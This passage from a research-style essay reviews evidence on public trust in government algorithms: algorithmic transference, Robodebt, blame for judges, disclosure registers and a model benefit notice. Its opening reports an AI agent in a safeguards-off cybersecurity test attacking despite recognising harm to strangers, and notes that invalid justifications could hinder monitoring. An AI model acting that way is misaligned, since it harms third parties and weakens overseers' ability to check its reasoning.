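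In one sense the model was very obedient, because it was pursuing the goal it was given. It attacked even though it could state the harm to strangers when asked. One could blame the goal for leaving out that harm, as in the fraud example, but writing it in might not have been enough. The institute's standard for good behaviour includes respecting limits as well as doing the task.

It is therefore much safer to believe that a tax formula will do as it's told than to believe the same of an agent. This matters for governments that plan to use agents widely, such as the United Arab Emirates. But a cybersecurity test with the safeguards off differs too much from work in a licensing office to show how such an agent would behave there.

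### Auditing an objective and auditing a motive

Defenders of algorithmic government can accept all of this and still prefer the machine. They reply that an auditor can read a written objective, while nobody can read an official's motives. An applicant may never learn that an official turned down a permit out of spite, but if a program turns it down because of a bad rule, someone can find the rule.

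The four cases give this reply some support. Anyone who knew the three percentages in the fraud example could have worked out the 49,500 false accusations before the system went live. Robodebt's averaging was a single rule, so once the government abandoned that rule, it could reduce every debt based on averaging to zero. If thousands of clerks had made bad guesses about people's income instead, someone would have had to find and reverse each guess. Köbis and colleagues also suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, though they didn't test this.

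This contrast is too favorable to machines, however. Auditors can learn quite a lot about officials from bank records, declared interests and patterns in their decisions, and many automated systems have no readable rule. A model trained on past cases can pick up an objective that nobody wrote down. In the die experiment, participants who used training data or a dial never had to write down a dishonest rule. An auditor might read an AI agent's reasoning instead, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like those they found could make monitoring harder.

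Auditors also need access to a model while there is still time to change it. Ofqual held back the full details of its grading model until results day, partly because pupils might have worked out their grades early. That concern was sensible, but the delay meant that outsiders could check the complete model only once pupils had their grades.

An audit also can't make anyone act on its findings. Robodebt's critics could see what was wrong with averaging without guessing at a hidden motive, and tribunals had ruled against it. The government still took almost three years from the end of 2016 to stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts. Finding out why required a royal commission with 115 witnesses and more than 300 hours of hearings, and it mostly investigated people's conduct.

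## How people change their minds after learning of failures

People tend to give up on an algorithm sooner than on a person after seeing both make mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named this tendency algorithm aversion. Their participants had no clear preference between an algorithm's advice and a human's before they knew how well either performed. After seeing the adviser make mistakes, they cut back on the algorithm's advice more than on the human's. Berger and colleagues (2021) later found an exception for algorithms that can learn, perhaps because people expect other machines to keep repeating their mistakes.

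Advice is easy to ignore, but someone claiming unemployment benefit can't choose whether a clerk or a computer calculates the payment, and will probably never see the computer's track record. They are more likely to read that a system failed somewhere else. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied what people conclude about other systems from such news.

### From one state's software to another's

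The 13 studies, published in 2023, had 3,724 participants in total. In the first, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In the real story an algorithm made the cut, but half of the participants read an altered version in which a person made it. Those who read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The others rated a person doing the same job in Kentucky. Two more studies used real stories about benefits in Britain and fraud accusations in Michigan.

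| Failure in the news story | Participants | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas cuts a disabled woman's care | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Britain miscalculates Universal Credit | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Michigan wrongly accuses a man of fraud | 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |

Longoni and colleagues call this pattern algorithmic transference. People generalize more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people. The gap was about half a point, or a third of a standard deviation, in these three studies, and it reached a full point in some of the later ones. People who worked in technology showed the pattern too, and in another study, scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference to it.

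Losing faith in the software could also cost people money. In three further studies, participants read about a failure and then rated how likely they would be to apply for a similar service if their own state used the same kind of decision-maker, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). For disability benefits, the average was 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's. Among 201 parents and expectant parents asked about cash help for poor families, the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. Many of these people would presumably apply anyway if they needed the money. But a family that doesn't claim because of a scandal in another state loses out even if its own state's software works perfectly.

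None of these studies had participants read about a system that worked, which is a weakness because some may already have expected more mistakes from algorithms than from people. Longoni and colleagues tried to address this in several studies by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of such benefit calculations were inaccurate. This gave both groups the same starting figure, but they may not have applied it equally to clerks and computers. The results are therefore better evidence of what people expect after a failure than of how much the failure changed their expectations.

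### Why one failure counts against other algorithms

The proposed explanation is that people see algorithms as all alike. Psychologists have long found that people see more variety in groups they belong to than in groups they don't, and algorithms are a group no person belongs to. In one study, 502 people rated how similar to one another the algorithms or people doing this kind of work were likely to be. The average similarity rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. A mediation analysis linked most of the transference to this difference.

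Mediation analysis can mislead, but here the researchers also changed the belief directly. They recruited another 403 participants and told some of them that states hire different contractors and that the algorithms therefore have very little in common.

| What participants read | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|
| The failure only | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The failure, and that the decision-makers differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

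With the extra message, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. This result is the best support for the explanation. It also makes a general dislike of algorithms a less likely cause, since people who simply dislike them should keep expecting the worst however much algorithms vary.

Whether people are making a mistake is less clear. Suppose a woman in Ohio thinks that 20% of states use faulty benefits software, and then learns that Michigan's is faulty. If *s* is the chance that Ohio uses the same product, and *p* is her original 20%, the chance that Ohio's software is faulty becomes:

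*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

If the two states never share software, she should stay at 20%. She should go up to 40% if there is a one in four chance that they do, and to 80% if the chance is three in four. Two clerks are never copies of the same product, so it makes sense to conclude less from a clerk's failure.

Government agencies sometimes use the same program, though Longoni and colleagues argue that real systems are unlikely to resemble one another because agencies build their own or hire different firms. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) note that at least four US states have used COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and at least 20 police agencies have used PredPol, which picks areas for extra patrols. Someone who hears that COMPAS failed in one state has good reason to worry about the others that use it.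 Even separate products can share a flaw if their buyers all ask for the same thing, such as finding as many fraud cases as possible.

### A human who makes the final decision

Human oversight also removed the gap between the error people expected from an algorithm and from a person. In one study, 304 people read about wrong disability calculations in Michigan and then judged a new arrangement in Ohio. The average expectation of error was 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person. It was 4.30 for an algorithm helping a person who made the final decision, about the same as for the person.

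Longoni and colleagues think a human supervisor keeps people from seeing the arrangement as one more machine. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the supervisor to catch mistakes. They had read about an unsupervised algorithm and then judged a supervised one, so they could reasonably expect fewer errors, whatever they thought about algorithms in general. The study shows that the promise of oversight reassures people, but it did not test whether the oversight worked.

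The gap between algorithms and people was larger among participants who were more uncomfortable with new technology. There was no clear gap among those who scored below about 3.2 on a five-point scale of discomfort, and the average score was 3.4. This part of the evidence is correlational, but a scandal seems to do the most damage among people who were already uneasy about technology.

### Dutch officials after the benefits affair

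Transference may affect officials as well as the public. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports a survey of 1,345 Dutch civil servants conducted in February 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were already preparing the survey when the childcare benefits affair brought down the government that January.

The civil servants had to choose which of three teachers should lose their job at the end of a contract. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a performance score from either an algorithm or human experts. The teacher with the lowest score had the best written evaluation. When the score came from an algorithm, 4.8% of civil servants chose to dismiss that teacher, compared with 8.6% when it came from experts. That is roughly 32 people against 59, a fairly small difference in the number of decisions, but larger than chance would usually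 produce.

In two earlier experiments with 1,509 Dutch citizens, the source of the score had made no clear difference (11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% the experts). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the affair explains the change. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance (6.9% against 8.8%).

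If that's right, officials applied what they learned about a tax office's risk model to a score for teachers, an unrelated task. But nobody had given civil servants the same test before the affair, so they may always have been warier of algorithms than other citizens, and those who follow news about government technology may be warier still.

The experiment also varied whether the teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch or a Moroccan surname. Earlier, citizens of Dutch descent had been more likely to dismiss this teacher when the surname was Moroccan (12.3% against 8.6%). The civil servants were less likely to do so (5.0% against 8.3%), whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts, which suggests that they had also learned something about discrimination by people. Some may have given the answers they thought were expected, since a government-owned programme ran the survey, but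 that wouldn't obviously make them trust an algorithm less than an expert.

### Losing out to an algorithm and reading about AI

In a field experiment, a bad personal experience had no effect on people's views, although one might expect it to matter more than news stories and scandals involving other people.

In February 2023, researchers surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked how much the workers supported using predictive algorithms instead of humans for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. They then offered further work, either a dull job for $1 or a more prestigious one for $3 that supposedly required seeing the bigger picture.

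Three days later, the workers learned which job they had got. The researchers assigned the jobs at random but told some workers that an algorithm had judged their suitability and others that a named member of staff had. Everyone's job was to read eight short comments by experts and rate how positive they were. The researchers also randomly varied whether the comments were about the future of AI or about fashion, and whether seven of the eight were positive or negative.

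A third survey followed four to seven days after the job, and 1,502 people completed it. It appeared to come from a different employer, so that workers wouldn't guess what the researchers wanted to hear.

Workers who believed that an algorithm had assigned them their jobs did not change their views on using algorithms for government decisions such as parole or food stamps, even if it had turned them down for the better job. They had noticed the algorithm, since nearly three quarters could still identify it in the last survey, and several had complained about it by name or suggested that it had a bug. It also affected their work, as they were less satisfied and put in less effort than those with a human boss.

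Reading comments about AI changed people's views, and the change lasted for days. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read mostly positive comments about AI became more supportive of algorithms in government, and those who read mostly negative ones became less supportive. The average shift was small, but it was substantial for some decisions. For deciding where to step up enforcement against illegal building, positive comments raised support by 12 percentage points and negative ones lowered it by 8. The comments had little effect on support for using algorithms in decisions about parole and restraining orders, which was lowest to begin with.

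Workers who were sceptical of AI at first became more favourable after reading positive comments, and those who were favourable at first became less so after reading negative ones. Negative comments had little effect on workers who were already sceptical. Overall, positive comments had the stronger effect, which doesn't fit the idea that one piece of bad news about AI outweighs any amount of good news.

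The researchers also asked which comment was most persuasive. Of the workers who read positive comments, 26% chose one about accuracy and 21% chose one about safety at work. Only 7% chose the argument that AI would be more consistent than people, who get emotional or tired, and 6% chose a similar one about human moods. This is weak evidence against the view that people like machines because they lack human weaknesses. But corruption is a different weakness from tiredness, and more workers might have chosen a comment about bribes.

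These results are compatible with the research on transference. A worker who misses out on $2 can't tell whether the algorithm's decision was right, so the experience isn't clear evidence of failure. The expert comments were predictions about what AI would do to society, not reports of failures, and such predictions bear more directly on government policy than who got the better job. A wrongful fraud accusation from a government computer would be both personal and about government, and might well have a much larger effect than missing out on $2 or reading the expert comments.

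### When the system works and people still feel they lose control

An algorithm doesn't have to fail for people to become uneasy about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,201 people in the UK to imagine how their country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and decisions on bail. Some texts described human officials doing the work. Others described an AI that brought benefits, such as faster tax refunds and lower costs. The rest described the same benefits and then added one of three risks:

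- **Dependency:** the government has let so many experts go that it can no longer manage without the AI.
- **Contestability:** people have little chance of getting a human to reconsider a wrong decision.
- **Assessability:** nobody outside the manufacturer can find out how the AI decides.

After each text, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over government decisions, both on seven-point scales. The text describing only the AI's benefits raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to 4.50.

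Adding any of the risks reversed the gain in trust and left trust lower than with human officials. People's sense of losing control rose to 5.43 when they read about dependency or assessability, and to 5.36 when they read about contestability. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people then wanted the state to use less AI, even though they had also read about the benefits.

Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government introduces AI, services improve and people are pleased, so it introduces more, until people notice how hard it would be to go back. This prediction covers years of politics and rests on a survey that took six and a half minutes, but the first step is already visible in the data, where people trusted a government with efficient AI more but also felt less in control of it.

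If machines do as they're told, they should increase the control of whoever gives the orders. The participants felt less in control even when the AI worked as intended, which suggests they didn't see themselves as the ones giving the orders. The "anonymous forces" beyond people's control mentioned in the survey could be a ministry or a software company as easily as a machine.

The size of the effects depends a lot on how the texts were worded. The text about human tax officials dwelt on tedious work, mistakes and late refunds, which probably made the AI look better. The risk texts were bleak, and each described more than one problem. In the tax version, the text on dependency also mentioned recent errors that nobody could trace, and the text on assessability mentioned suspicions that the AI favoured the wealthy. The experiment therefore can't show which risk people mind most, or how they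 would react to a calmer description.

The tax text on contestability is still a useful check on the finding that human oversight reassures people. It described an official who had to sign every tax assessment but had no time to check them and became a "mere rubber stamp". Trust fell and the sense of losing control rose sharply. Oversight seems to reassure people when they imagine that a person really decides, so a news story about rubber-stamping could remove that reassurance.

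### Outrage at machines and blame for officials

People who expect more failures from algorithms aren't necessarily angrier when the failures happen. Longoni and colleagues summarise research by Bigman and others that found people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Longoni and colleagues also describe other work in which people judged a company less harshly when an algorithm rather than an employee had caused harm, and found it more acceptable for a self-driving car to injure a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so.

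Someone can feel little outrage at a program because they think it meant no harm, yet still expect the next program to cause the same harm. The belief that machines want nothing may explain both reactions, since people who hold it see nobody to be angry with and no conscience that might stop the harm from happening again.

Jones-Jang and Park (2023) found in *How do people react to AI failure?* that two opposing reactions can occur together. In their first experiment, 541 Americans read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a plaintiff who lost a lawsuit over stolen savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an AI robot. People rated the AI as less fair than the humans (2.28 versus 2.72 on a five-point scale).

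Their analysis linked two beliefs to these ratings. People expected a machine to perform consistently, and judged it more harshly when it seemed inconsistent. They also judged it more leniently because they thought it had less control over the outcome, but this effect was smaller. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so the analysis is only suggestive. In addition, a death after surgery or a lost lawsuit doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, and a robot jury is strange enough to seem unfair even before it reaches a verdict.

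In *Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Canadian political scientist Coloumbe reports an experiment in which 8,000 people read about errors in public services made by either public servants or AI. Some errors were false positives, such as accusing an honest claimant, and others were false negatives, such as missing a fraudster. Coloumbe reports that respondents reacted strongly and negatively when AI made the errors and were indifferent to the type of error, but does not give the size of either effect.

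That indifference is surprising, since a false accusation can harm a claimant far more than a missed fraud harms the office. If people really don't distinguish between the two errors, their views may give governments little guidance on how many false accusations to risk to catch one more cheat. But a short description of an error may not have been enough for people to grasp what happens to the person accused.

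#### Following the computer's advice

Legal scholars and ethicists also worry that officials will use algorithms to escape blame. A judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice can point to the score if the decision turns out badly. A judge who ignored the score would have no such excuse, so following it is the safer choice for the judge.

Ozer and colleagues tested this with three representative samples of Americans. In their scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer, or both. The advice is either to release the driver, as the judge does, or to jail him.

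Following the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame. In the first study, people blamed a judge who had followed it more than one who had decided alone, by 9% of the length of the scale, and blamed a judge who had gone against it about 6% more. Both effects were small, and in the second study, with 1,423 people, neither was distinguishable from chance. The probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's.

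People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended release, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Many seem to have felt that judges should use their own judgment, and that relying on a computer was a failure to do the job. Individuals varied more than the averages suggest. People with a lot of trust in experts blamed the judge more for ignoring the algorithm than people with little trust in experts did.

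So the public may be more lenient towards machines without being more lenient towards the officials who use them. That is reassuring for democratic accountability, at least where a named judge could have decided otherwise. None of these experiments included a scenario like an automated benefits system, where no single official decides a claimant's case. The people responsible may be a minister who approved the scheme, a manager who set a threshold and a company that wrote the code, and it is much harder to know which of them to blame.

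### Bugs, biased data and bad rules

The main gap in this research is that none of these experiments compares people's reactions to harm caused by a bug, by biased records and by a bad rule correctly applied.

Most of the failures that Longoni and colleagues described were plain mistakes. In their news stories, a "poorly trained" system was to blame, or a state review had found most calculations wrong. They chose cases in which everybody could agree the decision was incorrect, and left more ambiguous errors to future research. Specification failures are often ambiguous, as in the dispute over England's exam grades.

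The experiments also did not measure, before and after a failure, whether people thought the machine was disinterested. The field experiment with online workers did question the same people several times, but about their support for algorithms. The closest evidence is from Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants readily suspected an AI's motives after reading that it had put money before ethics. But the researchers had described the AI as if it had a motive, not as faithfully applying someone else's bad rule.

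After a government algorithm makes a clear error, people probably expect more mistakes from other government algorithms than they would from other officials after a human error. This probably depends on how similar they believe the algorithms are. It does not mean they have stopped believing machines are impartial, because someone can think a machine is inaccurate without thinking it is biased or corrupt.

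We can only guess how people react to a specification failure. They might treat it as one more computer error and lose faith in algorithms generally, or they might blame the rule and whoever wrote it. In the second case, readers of a story about Robodebt would become more suspicious of other schemes from the same ministry, including those run by clerks, but wouldn't think much worse of an algorithm in a hospital.

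An experiment could distinguish these reactions. Three groups would each read a different version of a story about false benefit debts, caused by a coding error in one version, biased records in another and a correct calculation under a bad rule in the third. A fourth group would read about a system that worked. All participants would then rate the same ministry's clerks and an algorithm at an unrelated agency, and judge whether the software in their story had interests of its own. If answers varied about as much as in the studies of transference, 340 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

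## What to tell the public about government use of AI

An agency that uses an algorithm to check benefit claims has to tell claimants something about it. The agency could call the machine neutral or efficient, while a campaign group might reply that machines fail. The agency could also explain what instructions the machine follows, who chose them and how to appeal, though this is harder. All four messages can be true of the same system.

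### "The machine is neutral"

This message is correct that the software has no personal ties to influence its results and will give two people with identical records the same result, but it doesn't mention the people who chose what the software looks for. Claimants may also take "neutral" as a promise that the result will be fair.

People respond to how an algorithm is described. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that participants rated an algorithm described as fair 1.14 points fairer than the control group's algorithm. They rated a discriminatory one 1.09 points less fair and supported it 1.27 points less. Support was also 0.90 points lower for an "affirmative" algorithm, which favours disadvantaged groups. An agency that openly corrects for past discrimination may therefore be less popular than one that simply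 calls its software fair.

Claimants may not believe a government that calls its AI neutral. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey across the organisation's mostly rich member countries, in which only 35% of people were confident that government agencies using AI would treat the population fairly and without bias. Many people may think of machines as neutral in general, but not when a government uses them.

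We can only guess how the message affects people's sense of control. A claimant who believes the machine can't be biased may see little point in appealing, so the message could reassure claimants while disempowering them.

### "The machine is efficient"

People are more likely to believe that government AI will bring practical benefits than that agencies will use it responsibly. In the OECD survey, 43% were confident that AI would help agencies tailor services to individual needs, and 42% that it would cut costs. Fewer were confident that agencies would be open about how they used AI (34%) or protect personal information (32%). Confidence was limited overall, with 35% not confident about any of the six outcomes in the survey and 22% confident about five or six.

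Promises of efficiency have the clearest measured effects. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, these promises raised both trust in government and the sense of losing control.

Telling the public that AI is efficient leaves out what it does efficiently and who benefits. Savings for the agency can mean a lost day's work for a claimant who has to find old payslips. The OECD recommends starting with uses that visibly improve services, keeping human-supported channels open, and publishing the effects on service, equity and users' experience. This advice is sensible because it gives the public something to check besides cost.

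### "Machines fail"

Warnings that government algorithms can fail are accurate, as Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system show. But they usually leave out how often similar systems work and whether a failure came from a bug or from an instruction.

A good example of a campaign text comes from Data & Society, an American research institute. Chen (2025), in *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*, responded to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which had an "AI-first" strategy. The five-page sheet answers four "myths":

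| Myth | Chen's answer |
|---|---|
| AI can do the jobs of many federal workers | It can help, but it needs human expertise and judgement |
| AI is objective about which workers to fire and which programmes to cut | Its decisions reflect flawed assumptions and particular policies |
| AI can find waste and fraud | It wrongly cuts people off from services |
| Efficiency should come first in government | A narrow focus on efficiency pushes aside political solutions to people's needs |

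For the third answer, Chen cites Indiana, which signed a $1 billion contract to modernise its benefits system with technology for checking eligibility remotely. The state cancelled the contract after more than a million residents had lost or failed to get food stamps, health cover or cash benefits, an increase of 54% over three years. Some of these people presumably didn't qualify, so not all of these cases were mistakes.

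Only the second answer challenges the belief in neutrality. Chen argues that software can't carry out a policy without making policy decisions, and that DOGE was using AI to serve a political project. This argument holds however good the software is. The first answer, in which Chen calls AI "error-laden, biased, inaccurate, and dysfunctional", is weaker because AI has improved a great deal since March 2025 and such a broad description encourages readers to dismiss every system.

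Chen reports no test of the sheet's effect on readers. The sheet may change minds, or it may mostly please people who already agree. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to read the whole sheet, the second answer alone or an unrelated text. They could then ask these readers whether a benefits algorithm is impartial and whether they would apply for a benefit that used one.

### Should campaigners tell failure stories?

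Telling people about Robodebt may correct the belief that a computer can't be unfair, but it may also put them off a system that works. The second effect is likely because people tend to generalize from one government algorithm's failure to others, which is called algorithmic transference.

The best reason to tell the public about Robodebt anyway is that it can help people who get a wrong decision. People who assume the computer must be right may pay a bill they don't owe, and hearing about Robodebt gives them a reason to check the sums. Citizens also arguably have a right to know about a risk before their government exposes them to it. If an agency promises neutrality and says nothing about the risk, it will look dishonest as well as incompetent when a scandal comes out.

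The case for caution is that people with no connection to the scandal may stop applying for benefits after reading about it, and nobody records what they lose. The story may also leave readers thinking that computers are impartial, just less accurate than they had assumed.

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose a story reaches people who are all entitled to a benefit worth £1,000. A share *f* of them face a faulty system that will send each of them a wrongful bill for £2,000, and the story leads 10% of this group to appeal successfully when they would otherwise have paid. Everyone else faces a sound system, but the story stops 2% of them from applying. The story saves people more than it costs them if:

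*f* × 0.10 × 2,000 > (1 − *f*) × 0.02 × 1,000

This is true when *f* is above about 9%. Suppose the story also explains how to appeal and how other systems differ from the one that failed. If 20% of people with wrongful bills then appeal, and only 0.5% of the others are put off applying, the story is worth telling when *f* is above about 1.2%.

Nobody has measured these rates, but the second version of the story has some support. Longoni and colleagues nearly eliminated transference by telling people that different states' algorithms had little in common. A campaign should include this claim only where it's true.

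On balance, stories about harm from government AI seem worth telling when they identify the rule that caused the harm and the people who kept it in place. A story that presents the harm as a computer error could cause the same alarm without correcting the belief that computers are neutral.

### Instructions, owner and appeal

The fourth message gives claimants facts they can use. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes the legal case for it. Agencies often have to use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want to know. The paper argues that disclosing proxies and procedures helps deter bias by exposing it, and lets people challenge the basis of a wrong decision. This message doesn't compare the machine with the clerks it replaced, who may have been worse.

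Researchers have tested only parts of this message, and the results from Belgium are discouraging. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, describes two survey experiments on whether a government can persuade people that its AI is trustworthy. All participants read about three federal projects: spotting potholes, choosing tax returns to inspect for fraud, and tracking crowds through their phones so that ambulances could be nearby. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy, and that it isn't always clear why a program reaches a decision.

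The researchers then randomly added different reassurances:

| Experiment | Topic | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law | Independent data lawyers would supervise the projects |
| 1 | Ethics | Decisions would be fully explainable, and AI would not hunt for citizens' minor mistakes |
| 1 | Data | The government would use only its own data, or only anonymised data from companies |
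| 2 | Human involvement | Trained civil servants would evaluate the results before any final decision |
| 2 | Fairness | Civil servants would study each project for the risk of discrimination |
| 2 | Security | A permanent record would show every attempt to access data |

None of the reassurances made much difference. The fairness and security texts may have had a small positive effect in the second experiment, but the researchers didn't consider it robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their reactions far better than the texts did. Those who worried about privacy, for example, trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to share data.

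A reassuring paragraph has to overcome experiences like that of one respondent, who had lost benefits because a computer accidentally switched a date between them and their mother. The respondent described automated processes as making people "guilty until proven innocent". Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed government officials, who expected safeguards on each project to win trust, and people in campaigning organisations, who tended to judge new projects by scandals they already knew about.

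The promises in the experiment were general. They covered three very different projects at once and came straight after a warning. They included no error rates, no named official and no way to appeal. The experiment is good evidence that a government can't persuade people to trust its AI with a paragraph about principles, but weaker evidence that a specific notice about one decision would fail.

Finnish experiments on a single service had better results. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) tested how 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens judged automated decision-making in child protection. Being open about the algorithm and leaving discretion to a human each made it seem more legitimate. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effects, but they were larger among administrators.

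That difference was a surprise, because an earlier conference abstract, *AI in the Public Eye*, had predicted that citizens would value disclosure more than civil servants did. The difference also matters in practice, because administrators write the public notices and may overestimate how much a notice will reassure everyone else.

Agencies can also gain trust too easily. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments in which explaining an algorithm's recommendations increased citizens' trust, whatever form the explanation took. The study suggests that people may be responding to the effort to explain rather than the content. If so, an agency could increase trust with an explanation that contains almost no information.

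#### Why publishing the facts is not enough

The Netherlands has gone a long way towards publishing this kind of information. In April 2026 its register listed over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 government bodies, according to the government website Digital Government. *Algorithm Registers*, based on 27 interviews and 33 policy documents, found that public bodies chose selectively what to disclose, and that watchdogs and oversight authorities did not yet find the registers useful. According to Privacy-Web, the data protection authority found that only 5% of entries came with an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights when the Dutch register had about 1,000 entries.

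*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register, warns that disclosure can shift the work of holding government accountable onto the public without giving people the means to do it. A claimant who learns that a system is often wrong, but not whom to call, is arguably worse off than before, because they now worry about errors they have no way to correct.

Legal rights don't help people who haven't heard of them. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a machine alone makes a consequential decision about them. In an April 2025 survey of a Dutch citizens' panel, nearly two in five respondents didn't know about that right, according to PPC Land. The person who intervenes also needs to be able to change the decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines that person as someone with the competence and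 authority to do so, which rules out an official who only signs off on it.

### Naming the people in charge

Agencies may hesitate to name the company behind their software because the public thinks poorly of the industry's leaders. In November 2026, 33% of American adults had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*, Pew Research Center). In Britain, three in five people said they weren't fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*).

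Young Americans are even harsher. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey that asked over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Distrust was 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI and 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company. More than three in four distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026).

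These polls measure opinions of famous executives, not of benefits software. An agency that buys a company's model also usually decides what to use it for, so a notice that named only the company would give people someone to dislike but leave out the agency that chose the objective.

Nobody has directly tested whether telling people who sets a "neutral" machine's instructions changes how they see it. A test would describe the same software as neutral to everyone and tell only some people who set its instructions. Related evidence suggests that a name can help or hurt trust. In the experiment by Schiff and colleagues, Republicans trusted the sheriff more than the FBI.

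The effect of naming an agency can also change with an election. AP-NORC found in 2026 that 44% of Americans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Republicans' trust had risen since 2024 while Democrats' had fallen, so the same agency's name would now reassure different people than it would have in 2024.

The OECD survey suggests that people's view of whoever oversees the technology matters more than their view of how an agency handles data. People who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident in 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. For those who believed that agencies used personal data only for legitimate purposes, the difference was 0.25. The analysis controlled for trust in the national government, but these are still correlations, and a generally hopeful person might answer all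 these questions favourably.

How an organisation using an AI system behaves can matter to the public, as well as which organisation it is. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho's *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* reports a vignette experiment in which people favoured AI companies that explained their technology and asked the public for feedback. Technical performance mattered less. A public agency can do both, although the people it serves can't go elsewhere if it doesn't.

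If people trust a machine less once they are told who is in charge of it, their earlier trust depended partly on not knowing. An honest agency shouldn't want to rely on that, though it may be tempted to leave the name out.

### One notice written twice

Suppose a city uses software to choose which housing benefit claims its staff should check. The city, the people and the figures are invented. The first version of the notice claims neutrality:

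> **How we review your claim**
>
> We use an advanced computer system to review housing benefit claims. It has no personal interests and treats everyone the same. It is 95% accurate, so you can be confident of a fair review.

The second version describes the same system:

> **How we choose which claims to check**
>
> Our system picks out claims where we may be paying too much, and a caseworker checks each one and makes the decision. The system does not look for people we pay too little. When we decided how many claims to check, we did not count the time and worry that a check causes people who have done nothing wrong. Maria Lind, head of benefits, chose the system's aim and decides how many claims we check. Norvik Software built the system. Last year it picked out 10,000 of our 200,000 claims, and in 7,500 of them we were already paying the right amount. We also checked 2,000 of the other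 claims at random and found 20 overpayments, so the system probably missed about 1,900 in total. We will keep paying you during a check. If we decide against you and you disagree, you can call 555 0100 within 60 days, and someone who had no part in the decision will review it and can change it. Last year 1,000 people asked for a review, and 400 got a different decision.

Everything in the first notice is strictly true except its last clause. The system correctly flagged 2,500 overpaid claims and correctly left 188,100 others alone, so it was right about 190,600 of the 200,000 claims, or 95%. But three quarters of the people it flagged were getting the right amount.

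The choices in the second notice rest on a mixture of evidence and judgement:

| Part of the notice | Evidence for it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explanations raise trust, whatever their form | The explanation should give the real aim |
| What the city left out | No direct test | People should know which costs nobody counted |
| Who is responsible | Trust depends partly on which body controls a tool | The notice should name an official even if trust falls |
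| Error rates | People give accuracy a lot of weight when choosing between systems | The notice should separate needless checks from missed overpayments |
| Appeal | People prefer systems with a right of appeal, and many don't know their rights | Payments should continue during a check, and the city should publish how appeals turn out |

The line about what the city left out is the hardest to defend on the evidence, and a cautious lawyer would probably delete it. It may also lower support for the system. But it is the only line from which a reader would learn that the software can work exactly as designed and still treat people badly, which the claim of neutrality obscures.

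The city could test both notices before sending either. Each volunteer would read one notice, chosen at random, and then a made-up decision with enough detail to tell whether it was right or wrong. If the second notice works, it should lead more people to appeal wrong decisions than the first does, with little change in appeals against right ones and no drop in the number willing to apply for the benefit. A test that measured only trust might favour the first notice.
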